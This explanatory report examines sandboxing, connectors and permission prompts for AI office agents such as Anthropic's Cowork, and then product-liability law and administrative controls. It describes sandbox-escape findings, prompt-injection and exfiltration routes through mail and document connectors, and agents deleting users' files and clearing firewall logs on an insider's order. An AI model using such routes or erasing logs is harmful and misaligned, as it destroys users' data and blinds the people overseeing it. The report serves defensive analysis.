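In the February phishing exercise, the user's intent offered no protection because the deceived employee had submitted the harmful request. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

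A file boundary or an egress control would have worked only with the right settings. The Claude Code sandbox lets Claude read files outside the project folder by default, so someone would have had to block access to the keys beforehand. These limits also protect a deceived user only if that user can't lift them. The user can approve a new network address when the program requests it, and an employee who has just pasted in a colleague's prompt would quite possibly do so.

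After the exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt on the company's internal chat system. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that system, and the team added a marker to the discussion that would show if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Holes in the boundary

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac. In their test, the agent read and changed files far outside the folder they had connected, and no permission prompt appeared. They estimated that about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs had been exposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

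The design error was to share the Mac's whole disk with the virtual machine and rely on Linux inside it to keep Claude in its folder. A flaw in Linux let Claude take complete control of that system and then reach everything the Mac's logged-in user could, including the keys to cloud services. In May, Anthropic had written that only the chosen folder and Claude's settings were visible from inside the virtual machine. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, this was true only while Claude had an ordinary user's permissions in Linux.

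TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* quotes Accomplish AI's proposed fix, which was to share only the connected folders or at least make the shared disk read-only. Sharing only those folders is clearly better, because an agent that can read the whole disk can still leak its contents.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran tasks on Anthropic's servers by default, so an agent that escaped its sandbox there would not reach the user's Mac. The Next Web reported that people who kept running Cowork locally remained exposed unless they changed several advanced settings, which few office workers could do. That group has since shrunk to businesses with existing desktop installations and people on individual plans with older tasks. Linux's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, so an up-to-date virtual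 machine should resist this escape. If the whole disk is still shared, another flaw of the same kind would be just as serious.

The finding complicates Anthropic's claim that standard components hold while custom ones fail. In this case, a standard component failed first, and Anthropic's decision about the disk made the failure much worse.

Separately, the security company Armadin found that software already running on a Windows computer could take control of Cowork's sandbox and remove its network limits. Armadin reported this on 20 March, and Anthropic replied four days later that it didn't count as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That reply is reasonable for stolen files, since such an attacker can usually read the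 user's files anyway. It is less convincing if the virtual machine also gives the attacker somewhere to hide from a firm's security software. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) raised a similar concern about the computers of non-technical users.

### Why connectors weaken containment

A programmer can get a lot done with an agent confined to one project folder. Office work consists largely of email, calendars and shared documents, so an office worker has to give the agent access beyond that boundary before it is much use. Each connector makes the agent more useful but also gives data another way out.

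In the cloud version of Cowork, Anthropic makes connector requests from its servers, outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network limits don't cover them. Even if a firm turned off the sandbox's network access completely, an agent with a mail connector could still email the firm's invoices to anyone.

The number of possible routes also grows faster than the number of connectors. Suppose *r* connectors can bring in text from strangers and *s* connectors can send data out. An instruction that arrives through any of the *r* could make the agent send data through any of the *s*, which gives *r* × *s* combinations. Email, calendars and shared drives can usually do both, because strangers can send messages, invitations and documents. Three such connectors give nine combinations, and a fourth raises the number to 16. Some of these combinations are much more dangerous than others, but a worker adding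 the fourth connector sees only one new button.

Vetting the connector doesn't solve this. Anthropic points out that a connector can pass every check for malicious code and still fetch a poisoned document. A remote connector's operator can also change how it behaves after the user has approved it. If data leaks, the leak appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request. Anthropic recommends trying connectors from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. This is sensible advice for someone who can interpret the results, but an office worker who can't has good reason to leave the decision to somebody else.

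Limiting what a connector can do is more practical. In June, Anthropic (2026) added a Microsoft 365 connector for some business installations, and it requests read-only access by default. The connector adds one to *r*, because the agent can now read strangers' emails, but it adds nothing to *s*.

### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

The original Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure during startup made the product unusable. Claude couldn't reply to the user or help find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's control loop, the part that plans and chooses each action, onto the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails during a local session now, Claude can still read files and fetch web pages, but it can't run commands.

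Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the machine still confines the code that Claude runs. But according to its architecture overview, in local sessions Claude now reads and writes files and fetches web pages directly on the user's computer, where the app's own permission checks keep it to the connected folders. For these actions, Anthropic's software has replaced a separate machine as the safeguard, and something outside the machine can now grant an exception.

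Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools. Inside the machine, they were harder to audit, broke when it updated, and couldn't work with other local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

Isolation also prevented the firm's security team from monitoring Cowork as it worked. Many companies install software on every computer to detect suspicious behaviour, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single program whose internal activity it can't inspect. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this "is not the same as live monitoring". Moving tasks to the cloud doesn't help, because the security software can't monitor Anthropic's servers either.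 This loss is worst for people who can't recognise an attack themselves, because the security team might have noticed it for them.

Users have also had smaller problems. On 16 April 2026, some couldn't start Cowork until Anthropic released an update about two hours after it began investigating. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork not starting for some users* (2026) reports the problem but not its cause. In June, Anthropic added a warning about low disk space and a way to free some up. It also fixed bugs that unnecessarily blocked access to folders or caused repeat prompts about folders the user already trusted.

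The cloud version avoids the startup and disk problems, but it sends any local file that Claude opens to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that very large files may be slower, that scheduled cloud tasks can't use local folders, and that other tasks can reach the user's computer only while the desktop app is open.

### Measured losses in speed and success

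Isolation itself adds little to the user's wait. *Airlock* (2026) tested a strong sandbox with OpenClaw and found that the computer's processing time per task rose by 33 percent, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The user's total wait rose by 7 percent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Adding a ledger of the agent's activity brought the wait to 95 seconds.

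Restrictions on what the agent can do have greater drawbacks. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under three policies. The first gave the agent unlimited administrator access to the computer, and the second removed only the administrator rights. The third and strictest also limited the network to the approved list and made most of the disk read-only. It lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the cost per task by 16 to 167 percent.

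The strict policy made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, the results were:

| Outcome | No limits | No administrator rights | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights. Adding the network and disk limits took away less than two more points, although these limits provide much of the protection for the user's data. Sorting invoices shouldn't need administrator rights, so an office agent might lose less than these coding agents did. But the tasks were all technical, and nobody seems to have run the same test on office work.

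The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks that needed a different approach under the strict policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, while it hardly changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. The agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. They tried other routes, often until time ran out, and even their successful runs used 26 percent more tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about the limits in advance, so a warning might have saved some of this effort.

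For non-experts, the extra wrong answers are more worrying than the delays. When an agent writes a makeshift program to work around a blocked download, a programmer can test it, but an office worker may accept the result without checking.

### Do strict limits drive users to turn them off?

People remove safeguards that get in their way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to skip some prompts, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

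A strict limit can prevent less harm than a looser one if people often turn it off. Suppose a strict limit prevents 95 percent of harm when it is on, but people turn it off in a quarter of their sessions. If harm is spread evenly across sessions, the limit prevents 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71 percent, of it. A looser limit that prevents 80 percent and that everyone leaves on would do better. The strict limit would do even worse if people turned it off mostly for their riskiest work.

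But the Claude Code figures are about permission prompts, not sandboxes. People turned off a system that kept asking them questions, and a boundary can reduce how often it asks, as Claude Code's sandbox did. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated reviewer because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. People probably turn off limits less often when the limits interrupt them less. But Anthropic hasn't published how often users turned off the checks before and after either change, so nobody outside the company can confirm this.

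A worker who needs the agent to send a report will look for a way around a network block, even if the block never triggers a prompt. A firm can find many of these conflicts before giving anyone the agent by running its routine tasks under the planned limits. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, 83.5 percent of the extra failures on solvable tasks came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, which a trial run could identify. The firm could then install the missing software inside the boundary, or allow one narrow route for the report, before workers have a reason to remove the limits themselves.

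## Foreseeable misuse and warnings in product law

When a customer switches off a sandbox, or approves a deletion without reading it, the maker can argue that it warned against doing so. Makers of tyres, saws and refuse trucks used this defence long before AI agents went on sale. No court appears to have decided whether an agent that destroys its user's files has a defective design, so the older cases are the best guide.

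### The American test for a defective design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts borrow from the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Institute adopted the current one for products, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, in 1997. Section 2, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, covers manufacturing defects, defective designs and inadequate warnings.

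Under section 2(b), a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". To win, an injured person therefore has to propose a better design, not just show that the product was dangerous. Most American courts require something similar, and Texas requires it by statute.

In deciding whether the alternative design was reasonable, a jury can weigh factors such as how likely and how serious the harm was, how much the alternative would have cost, how much less useful it would have made the product, which warnings came with the product, and what the maker's advertising led people to expect.

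Comment l (the letter L), an official note to section 2, deals with makers who issue a warning instead of changing the design. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of the product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The drafters reasoned that a warning may never reach the user, and that users who do see it may be inattentive or have little motivation to obey. If no reasonable safer design exists, a good warning is normally enough for the remaining risk. ISO 12100 gives warnings roughly the same role for machinery.

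The previous Restatement, from 1965, took nearly the opposite view. Under its comment j, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when they did was not defective. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article for lawyers in South Carolina, finds an obvious conflict between the two Restatements' comments. Some states still follow the older one, so the value of a warning depends partly on where the lawsuit takes place.

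In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied comment l to a very clear warning. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned that this could kill him, showed a worker flying through the air, and listed several precautions. Martinez took none of them, but he had just removed a 16-inch tyre from the same rim and thought the new one would fit. A co-worker also testified that the shop's machine for holding tyres down was broken.

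Martinez argued that a stronger bead, the loop of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, would have prevented the explosion. He didn't complain about the label. An expert for Goodrich, the manufacturer, testified that the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch in a mismatched rim, while the stronger one would hold until at least 130. Three competitors had adopted the stronger type between 1977 and 1982. The court upheld the verdict for Martinez by five votes to four, treating the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh. The dissenters would have held that such a clear warning made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law.

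### A refuse truck and a saw

Comment l takes one of its illustrations from a Massachusetts case, *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (Abrams, 1978). Leslie Uloth was filling in for a sick colleague on a town refuse truck. Ten minutes into the job, he started the blade that compacts the rubbish, heard the engine speed up and jumped onto the rear step because he thought the truck was leaving. He lost his balance, and his foot slipped to where the blade sheared past the edge of the hopper. The blade cut off his foot.

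The makers argued that the truck had worked as intended and that anyone could see the danger. They also pointed out that the jury had not found their warnings negligent. Justice Abrams accepted none of this as a complete defence. A warning doesn't prevent injuries caused by instinct, forgetfulness or "momentary inadvertence", she wrote, and a worker may have to choose between using a dangerous machine and losing the job. A designer can foresee these risks and add a safeguard. Uloth's expert had described several safeguards that would not have made the truck much less efficient, so the court upheld the verdict for Uloth. A federal appeals court cited this opinion of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court as authority in 2026.

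The warning did protect the maker in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (Wilkinson, 1999). Wilson Hood bought a mitre saw with two guards around its blade. The next day, the guards stopped the blade from passing all the way through a piece of wood about four inches high. He took off the blade, undid four screws, removed the guards, put the blade back and finished the cut. He kept sawing without the guards for about 20 minutes, until the blade flew off, severed part of his thumb and cut his leg.

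The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against removing the guards. Hood had read the manual and was experienced with power tools, according to the trial court's opinion in *Hood v. Ryobi North America, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 1998). He said he had thought the guards were only meant to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade, and hadn't known the blade could come loose.

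Chief Judge Wilkinson, applying Maryland law, ruled for Ryobi. A warning doesn't have to describe every possible accident, and a label that tried to would be too long to read. Wilkinson agreed that everyone's attention lapses and that a warning shouldn't excuse a maker from guarding against this. But Hood had taken "affirmative steps to remove the safety guards", and Maryland law didn't require Ryobi to predict that a customer would defy clear and simple instructions.

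The two results differ mainly because of what the makers built. The refuse truck had no guard at the dangerous point, so a single slip was enough to lose a foot. Ryobi supplied guards, and Hood had to work to remove them with a screwdriver. The wording of the warnings mattered less. Wilkinson cited an earlier Maryland case about saws sold without blade guards, in which general advice to keep hands out of the blade's path did not defeat the claim.

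The rarity of similar accidents also helped Ryobi. The company said it had sold thousands of these saws, and Hood could identify only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier. Wilkinson inferred that nearly all customers left the guards on.

Another court might have sent Hood's claim to a jury. Wilkinson relied partly on the old comment j, and the guards blocked a cut the saw could otherwise make, which gives people a reason to remove them. In another case about a mitre saw used without its guard, the federal district court in New Hampshire refused to rule for the makers before trial, although they argued the danger was obvious.

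### Defences based on what the user knew

A maker usually has no duty to warn people about an obvious danger, such as the sharpness of a knife. In Massachusetts and Texas, though, obviousness doesn't excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. Otherwise, as Abrams pointed out, the law would encourage blatantly bad designs. The danger of letting an AI agent run a deletion command may be obvious to a programmer but not to an office worker, and neither can easily see an instruction written in white text on a white page.

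Makers can also argue that the injured person knowingly accepted the risk. This defense depends on what that person understood. In Uloth's case, the court considered that he had a learning disability, had left school after the eighth grade, had little experience with machinery and had received no instruction about the blade. By the same reasoning, a worker who can't understand a shell command hasn't accepted the risk of running it just by pressing "Allow". A programmer who read the command before approving it would find it much harder to argue that they hadn't accepted the risk.

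The sophisticated-user defence depends on what people in a trade should know, even if the person injured didn't know it. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), where a trained air-conditioning technician sued the maker for not warning him about a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. The defence mainly applies to claims about missing warnings and doesn't show that the design was safe. It could defeat a developer's claim about not being warned that shell commands can delete files, but it would do little against a similar claim from an office worker using a product marketed for office work.

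A maker that offers a safeguard as an option may avoid liability if the buyer knowingly declined it. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court rejected a claim over a school bus sold without a reversing alarm, because the bus company that bought it had known about the alarm and declined it. The court limited this defence to well-informed buyers who can weigh the risk themselves, and to products that are reasonably safe in some normal uses without the option. Cowork's no-delete mode is also an optional safeguard. A firm whose IT department considered the mode and rejected it would be in much the same position as the bus company, but a worker who never noticed the setting would not.

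### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states must have national laws implementing it in force by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 fixed the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither this directive nor the one it replaces.

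Software counts as a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in the version adopted by the Council of the European Union, say this applies whether the software runs on the user's device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. They also say that a developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. In the United States, it is still unsettled whether software counts as a product.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable uses and the particular needs of the people the product is meant for. It judges by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by what the injured person expected. So installing Claude Code, a tool for developers, doesn't entitle an accountant to a product that is safe for accountants, but the maker of an agent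 for office workers has to design for people who can't read commands.

Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse in concentration by someone using a machine. This example closely resembles approval fatigue, though recitals guide courts and don't bind them as articles do.

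The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. They don't have to propose a better design, as they would under section 2(b), though evidence of one would presumably help. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product defective. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that either is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

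Two further provisions suit AI agents particularly well. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability, so if a defect in an agent lets an attacker's hidden instruction delete someone's photographs, the attacker's role doesn't reduce what the maker owes. The maker also can't escape liability for software it still controls by showing that the defect came from a later update or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

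Agents already on sale before 9 December mostly stay under the old directive, which didn't mention software. But their makers change them constantly, and a large enough update may bring an old agent under the new rules, though courts will have to decide how large. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, which may protect volunteers who contribute to a project like OpenClaw. The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds the same code into a product it sells.

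### Article 9 of the AI Act

Product liability compensates people after an accident, while the EU's AI Act sets rules that makers of certain AI systems must follow before selling them. One of these rules, *Article 9* (in the European Commission's online guide to the Act), requires makers of high-risk systems to identify hazards, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use.

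The order is close to the hierarchy of controls. The maker first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it provides information and, where appropriate, training. Completing all three steps isn't enough unless the residual risk is acceptable.

Makers also have to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the "deployer", and the setting in which the deployer will probably use the system. The AI Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority in the course of their work, which for an office agent will usually be the firm. A maker might therefore argue that it expected the firm's IT department to understand shell commands, even if the person at the keyboard doesn't. The requirement to consider the setting weakens that argument, because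 the maker knows who will be answering the prompts.

The article is slightly inconsistent about misuse. Makers must evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but one paragraph describes the safety measures as addressing risks from intended use, while a later one refers to all the risks evaluated. The later wording fits the article's purpose better, since evaluating the risks of misuse would have little point if makers could then ignore them.

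Article 9 won't apply to anyone for another year. The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

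Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. Annex III lists areas of use such as biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. In the 2026 regulation, "Agentic AI" appears only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. Under that regulation, AI meant solely for automation, convenience or helping users doesn't perform a safety function, which keeps most office agents out of the second high-risk category.

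Article 9 therefore doesn't cover an agent for tidying invoices, but it would probably cover one designed to rank job applicants or decide which private customers get credit, even if it used the same model, tools and permission prompts. This scope makes sense for a law concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means the Act's best provision on user knowledge won't protect most of the people who need it.

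The AI Act will also affect compensation claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect when a product does not meet a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, somebody harmed by a high-risk agent may be able to invoke this presumption by showing a breach of Article 9 of the AI Act.

### Is approving an unread prompt foreseeable misuse?

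Suppose the invoice agent proposes the ".pdf" version of the deletion command, the worker presses "Allow" without reading it, and the agent deletes the invoices. The agent's maker could compare the worker to Hood, since pressing a button is a deliberate act and the prompt appeared at the right moment.

Uloth is the better comparison. Hood dismantled a safeguard, while the office worker used the product in the ordinary way and answered its prompt. Wilkinson also excused Ryobi because its warnings were "easy to understand and obey". A line of shell code is neither for an office worker, who might have approved it even after reading it with full attention. Approving an unread prompt is therefore very probably foreseeable under both American and European law, and it is doubtful whether it counts as misuse at all.

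Turning on full access is closer to what Hood did. A developer who finds the sandbox in the way, reads a clear warning and switches it off has removed a guard the maker supplied. But Wilkinson's reasoning depended on hardly anyone removing the guards, whereas Claude Code users often turn off the permission checks. The maker's case is also weaker if one click removes the safeguard, because people can easily click on impulse or by mistake.

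Foreseeable behaviour can still be careless. Under the Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and most American states reduce damages on the same basis. The jury found that Martinez was not negligent, but he had reasons for his mistake that a worker who approved 50 prompts without reading them might not have.

### Is a virtual machine a reasonable alternative design?

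An American claimant has to show that an alternative design would have prevented or reduced the harm they suffered. Whether a virtual machine meets that test depends on the accident. It wouldn't have saved invoices that an agent deleted from a folder a worker had shared with it, so the claimant in that case should propose a different design, such as one that keeps a copy of every deleted file for 30 days.

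The Texas Supreme Court required the safety benefits of an alternative to be foreseeably greater than its costs, including any loss of usefulness. As an invented example, suppose the copies cost $2 per user per year, and that without them one user in 5,000 would lose files worth $20,000 each year. The copies then save $20,000 ÷ 5,000, or $4 per user, which is twice their cost. If only one user in 20,000 has such a loss, the saving is $1 and the maker has the better argument. A virtual machine would save nothing in this accident, even if it cost very little.

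A virtual machine is a much stronger proposal for a safer design when the agent destroys something outside the folder, like the home folders that Shumer and Guillemot lost. Anthropic's original version of Cowork ran in a virtual machine, so the company could hardly claim that this was impractical for office work. Courts have found such evidence persuasive. In Martinez's case, the competitors' stronger beads helped show that the alternative was feasible. Iowa State University's summary of *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc* (2011) describes a saw maker that had seen a device in 2000 that retracts the blade when it touches flesh. In 2011, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker over a saw without the device.

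The maker's best reply is that isolation can block useful work and that it hides the agent's activity from a firm's security software. Goodrich similarly argued that a tyre with a stronger bead would survive inflation on the wrong rim and then burst on the road. The Texas court agreed that an alternative mustn't introduce equal or greater dangers. But neither of Goodrich's witnesses could name anyone who had been hurt that way, and the jury was free to reject the argument. A maker of agents would likewise need evidence of attacks that went unnoticed because of the virtual machine.

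A full virtual machine may reduce a coding agent's usefulness too much to be a reasonable alternative design. The argument for a sandbox that is on by default is stronger, because several competing products already include one.

### Does a published approval rate show that the maker knew?

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most permission prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic's interpretation of its own rate, as a sign that many people approve by reflex, would help a claimant more. The claimant could also cite Anthropic's experiment in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and its advice that Cowork users shouldn't expect to validate every command. Together, these would make it very hard for Anthropic to say it hadn't expected people to approve commands without reading them.

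The jury in Martinez heard the same kind of evidence: trade association minutes from 1972 that mentioned mismatched tyres, a 1976 test in which Goodrich burst one, and 34 other lawsuits. But knowing about a danger is not the same as gross negligence. An appeals court cancelled the jury's punitive damages because it found no evidence of gross negligence, and the Texas Supreme Court did not change that part of the ruling.

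Under section 2(b), a claimant only has to show that the risk was foreseeable. Proof that the company actually knew of the risk helps but isn't required. This reduces the unfairness to companies that measure and publish their users' behaviour, because a competitor that ran no experiment can read Anthropic's, and a court could find the same behaviour foreseeable for both. If only the companies that published such findings were liable, companies would have a reason not to study how their users behave.

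Later improvements are weaker evidence of a defect. The Texas court let Martinez's jury hear that Goodrich had adopted the stronger bead in other tyres a year after making his tyre. Federal courts now generally exclude evidence of changes made after an accident when it is offered to prove a defect, but they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes that. Under the European directive, a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

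### The maker's best defence

In the United States, a maker's first defence can be that an agent is not a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods and excludes services, and an agent that runs on the maker's servers for a monthly fee closely resembles a service. This defence has become less secure. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case, which concerned a teenager's death rather than a loss such as deleted files. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, proposed to treat AI systems as products.

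The type of loss gives the maker a better defence. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. But the Restatement allows people to claim financial losses that result from damage to their property, so a firm that has to reconstruct its invoices could argue that the files were property. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property, mostly in insurance disputes. If the agent leaks the invoices but leaves the originals intact, the firm's argument for property damage is even weaker.

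European law is clearer, but it gives the invoice folder less protection. The Directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. A freelancer who keeps client invoices and household bills in one spreadsheet therefore cannot claim for its loss. If a defective product ruins a laptop the freelancer uses for both work and private life, the Directive does cover the laptop, because it excludes physical property only when the owner uses it exclusively for work.

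| What happened | EU Product Liability Directive | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a firm's invoices | No compensation | Uncertain, because files may not count as property |
| The agent deletes family photos for good | Covers material losses, such as the cost of recovery, but sentimental value only if national law allows | Uncertain for the same reason, and the photos may have no market value |
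| The agent deletes family photos, and a free backup restores them | Probably nothing to compensate | Little or no loss to claim |
| The agent sends suppliers' bank details to a stranger | Not covered, though data protection law may apply | Mostly financial loss, so usually a matter for contract or privacy law |

The contract is also likely to favour the maker. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. Under the European directive, no contract can limit what the maker owes an injured person, but this applies only to claims the directive covers, which don't include one for the firm's invoices. In the United States, the Restatement stops sellers of new products from using such terms against people with physical injuries, but it gives no similar protection for lost files. American courts also often enforce a limit on damages that one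 business has accepted from another.

The maker would then defend the design itself. It could point out that the worker chose the folder, that Cowork offered a mode without deletion, and that the program waited for permission before permanently deleting anything. This defence is respectable if the firm had an administrator who understood those choices, but it is weak against a lone office worker, because the maker left the last technical decision to someone it knew couldn't make it.

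A court could therefore find the maker's design defective, and the maker could still owe nothing for the invoices. A firm that wants compensation would do better to negotiate it in the contract before anyone connects the folder.

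## Risks left to rules, training and administrators

A virtual machine can keep an agent inside the folder a firm picks, but someone at the firm has to recognize that "Invoices 2026" is fine to share while "Finance" also holds the payroll. People also have to decide which connectors to add, whether the agent's summary is correct and who may receive it, although software can narrow the options or enforce their decisions.

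| Decision | Remaining safeguard | Who operates it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which folder to share | A list of permitted folders | An administrator | Months later, somebody saves payroll files in a permitted folder |
| Which connectors to add | Approval before first use | An administrator who knows what the job needs | The administrator checks who made the connector but not what strangers can send through it |
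| Whether the summary is correct | Comparison with the invoices | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper reads the summary, finds it plausible and never opens an invoice |
| Who may receive it | Confirmation before sending | The worker | The colleague has changed jobs and should no longer see the figures |

Software can take over part of each decision, such as adding up the invoices and comparing the total with the summary, but it can't decide whether a disputed invoice belongs in the total. The bookkeeper can, at least while they still know the accounts well. If the agent has prepared every summary for two years, a new bookkeeper may never have learned to recognize a wrong one.

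### Enforced rules and remembered rules

A firm can build some administrative controls into software. If it tells staff in a memo not to share the Finance folder, every worker has to remember the rule every time. If an administrator blocks the folder, the block is an engineering control for workers, even those who never read the memo. It is still an administrative control for the administrator, who has to choose the right folders and keep the list up to date.

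**Permitted folders and connectors** are the easiest rules to enforce. Anthropic lets business customers set Cowork's folder list through the software that IT departments use to configure staff computers. A connector list can start empty. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only GovTech employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without MCP servers. During that period, GovTech built central logging and a route to approved servers, and planned to start with a server for the design tool Figma.

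**Centrally locked settings** stop users from loosening a limit. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the starting mode, switch off the automated reviewer, or add actions that the reviewer must refuse even if a user asks for them. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A badly chosen setting would also affect everyone it is applied to, so it makes sense to try new settings on a few people first.

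**Separate credentials** let a firm cut off an agent without locking out the worker it serves. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, with permissions that expire and never exceed those of the user who authorises it. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential listing the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director still has to judge what a reasonable payroll is, but nobody has to watch each payment to enforce the total limit.

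An agent's credentials become a risk when nobody reviews them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access, including the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

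**Activity logs** prevent nothing by themselves, but a firm can use them to find out which invoices were sent out and whom to warn. The agencies advise keeping agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. In another of their examples, a malicious insider tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies also admit that agents produce so much repetitive data that useful signals are hard to find. If nobody has time to read the logs, they are mainly useful after the damage has happened.

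**Staff training** can't be fully enforced, because a firm can lock the agent until a worker finishes a course but can't make the worker remember it months later.

**Incident reporting** also relies on people, and those who know most about an accident may have the strongest reason to hide it. A worker who approved a bad deletion may hope that nobody notices, while the backups that could repair it expire. Reports also matter outside the firm. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank priorities for AI security. They placed sharing incident and threat information second in importance and permission frameworks for agents third. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. The experts had AI labs, industry and government in mind, but these groups can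 learn of an office accident only if somebody in the office reports it.

**Bans** can be at either end of the hierarchy of controls. Blocking installation counts as elimination, at least on the firm's computers, whereas a policy alone is only an instruction. A worker who finds the agent useful may ignore the policy and run the agent on a personal laptop, where none of the firm's limits apply. IMDA advises organisations not to use OpenClaw as supplied for systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and not to install it on people's main devices if those hold sensitive data. A partial ban like this is easier to accept because people can still use the agent elsewhere.

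### What official guidance asks of makers, firms and users

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out giving an agent access to a folder of suppliers' bank details. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping before automating it. Dropping an unneeded process is the simplest way to eliminate the risk of automating it.

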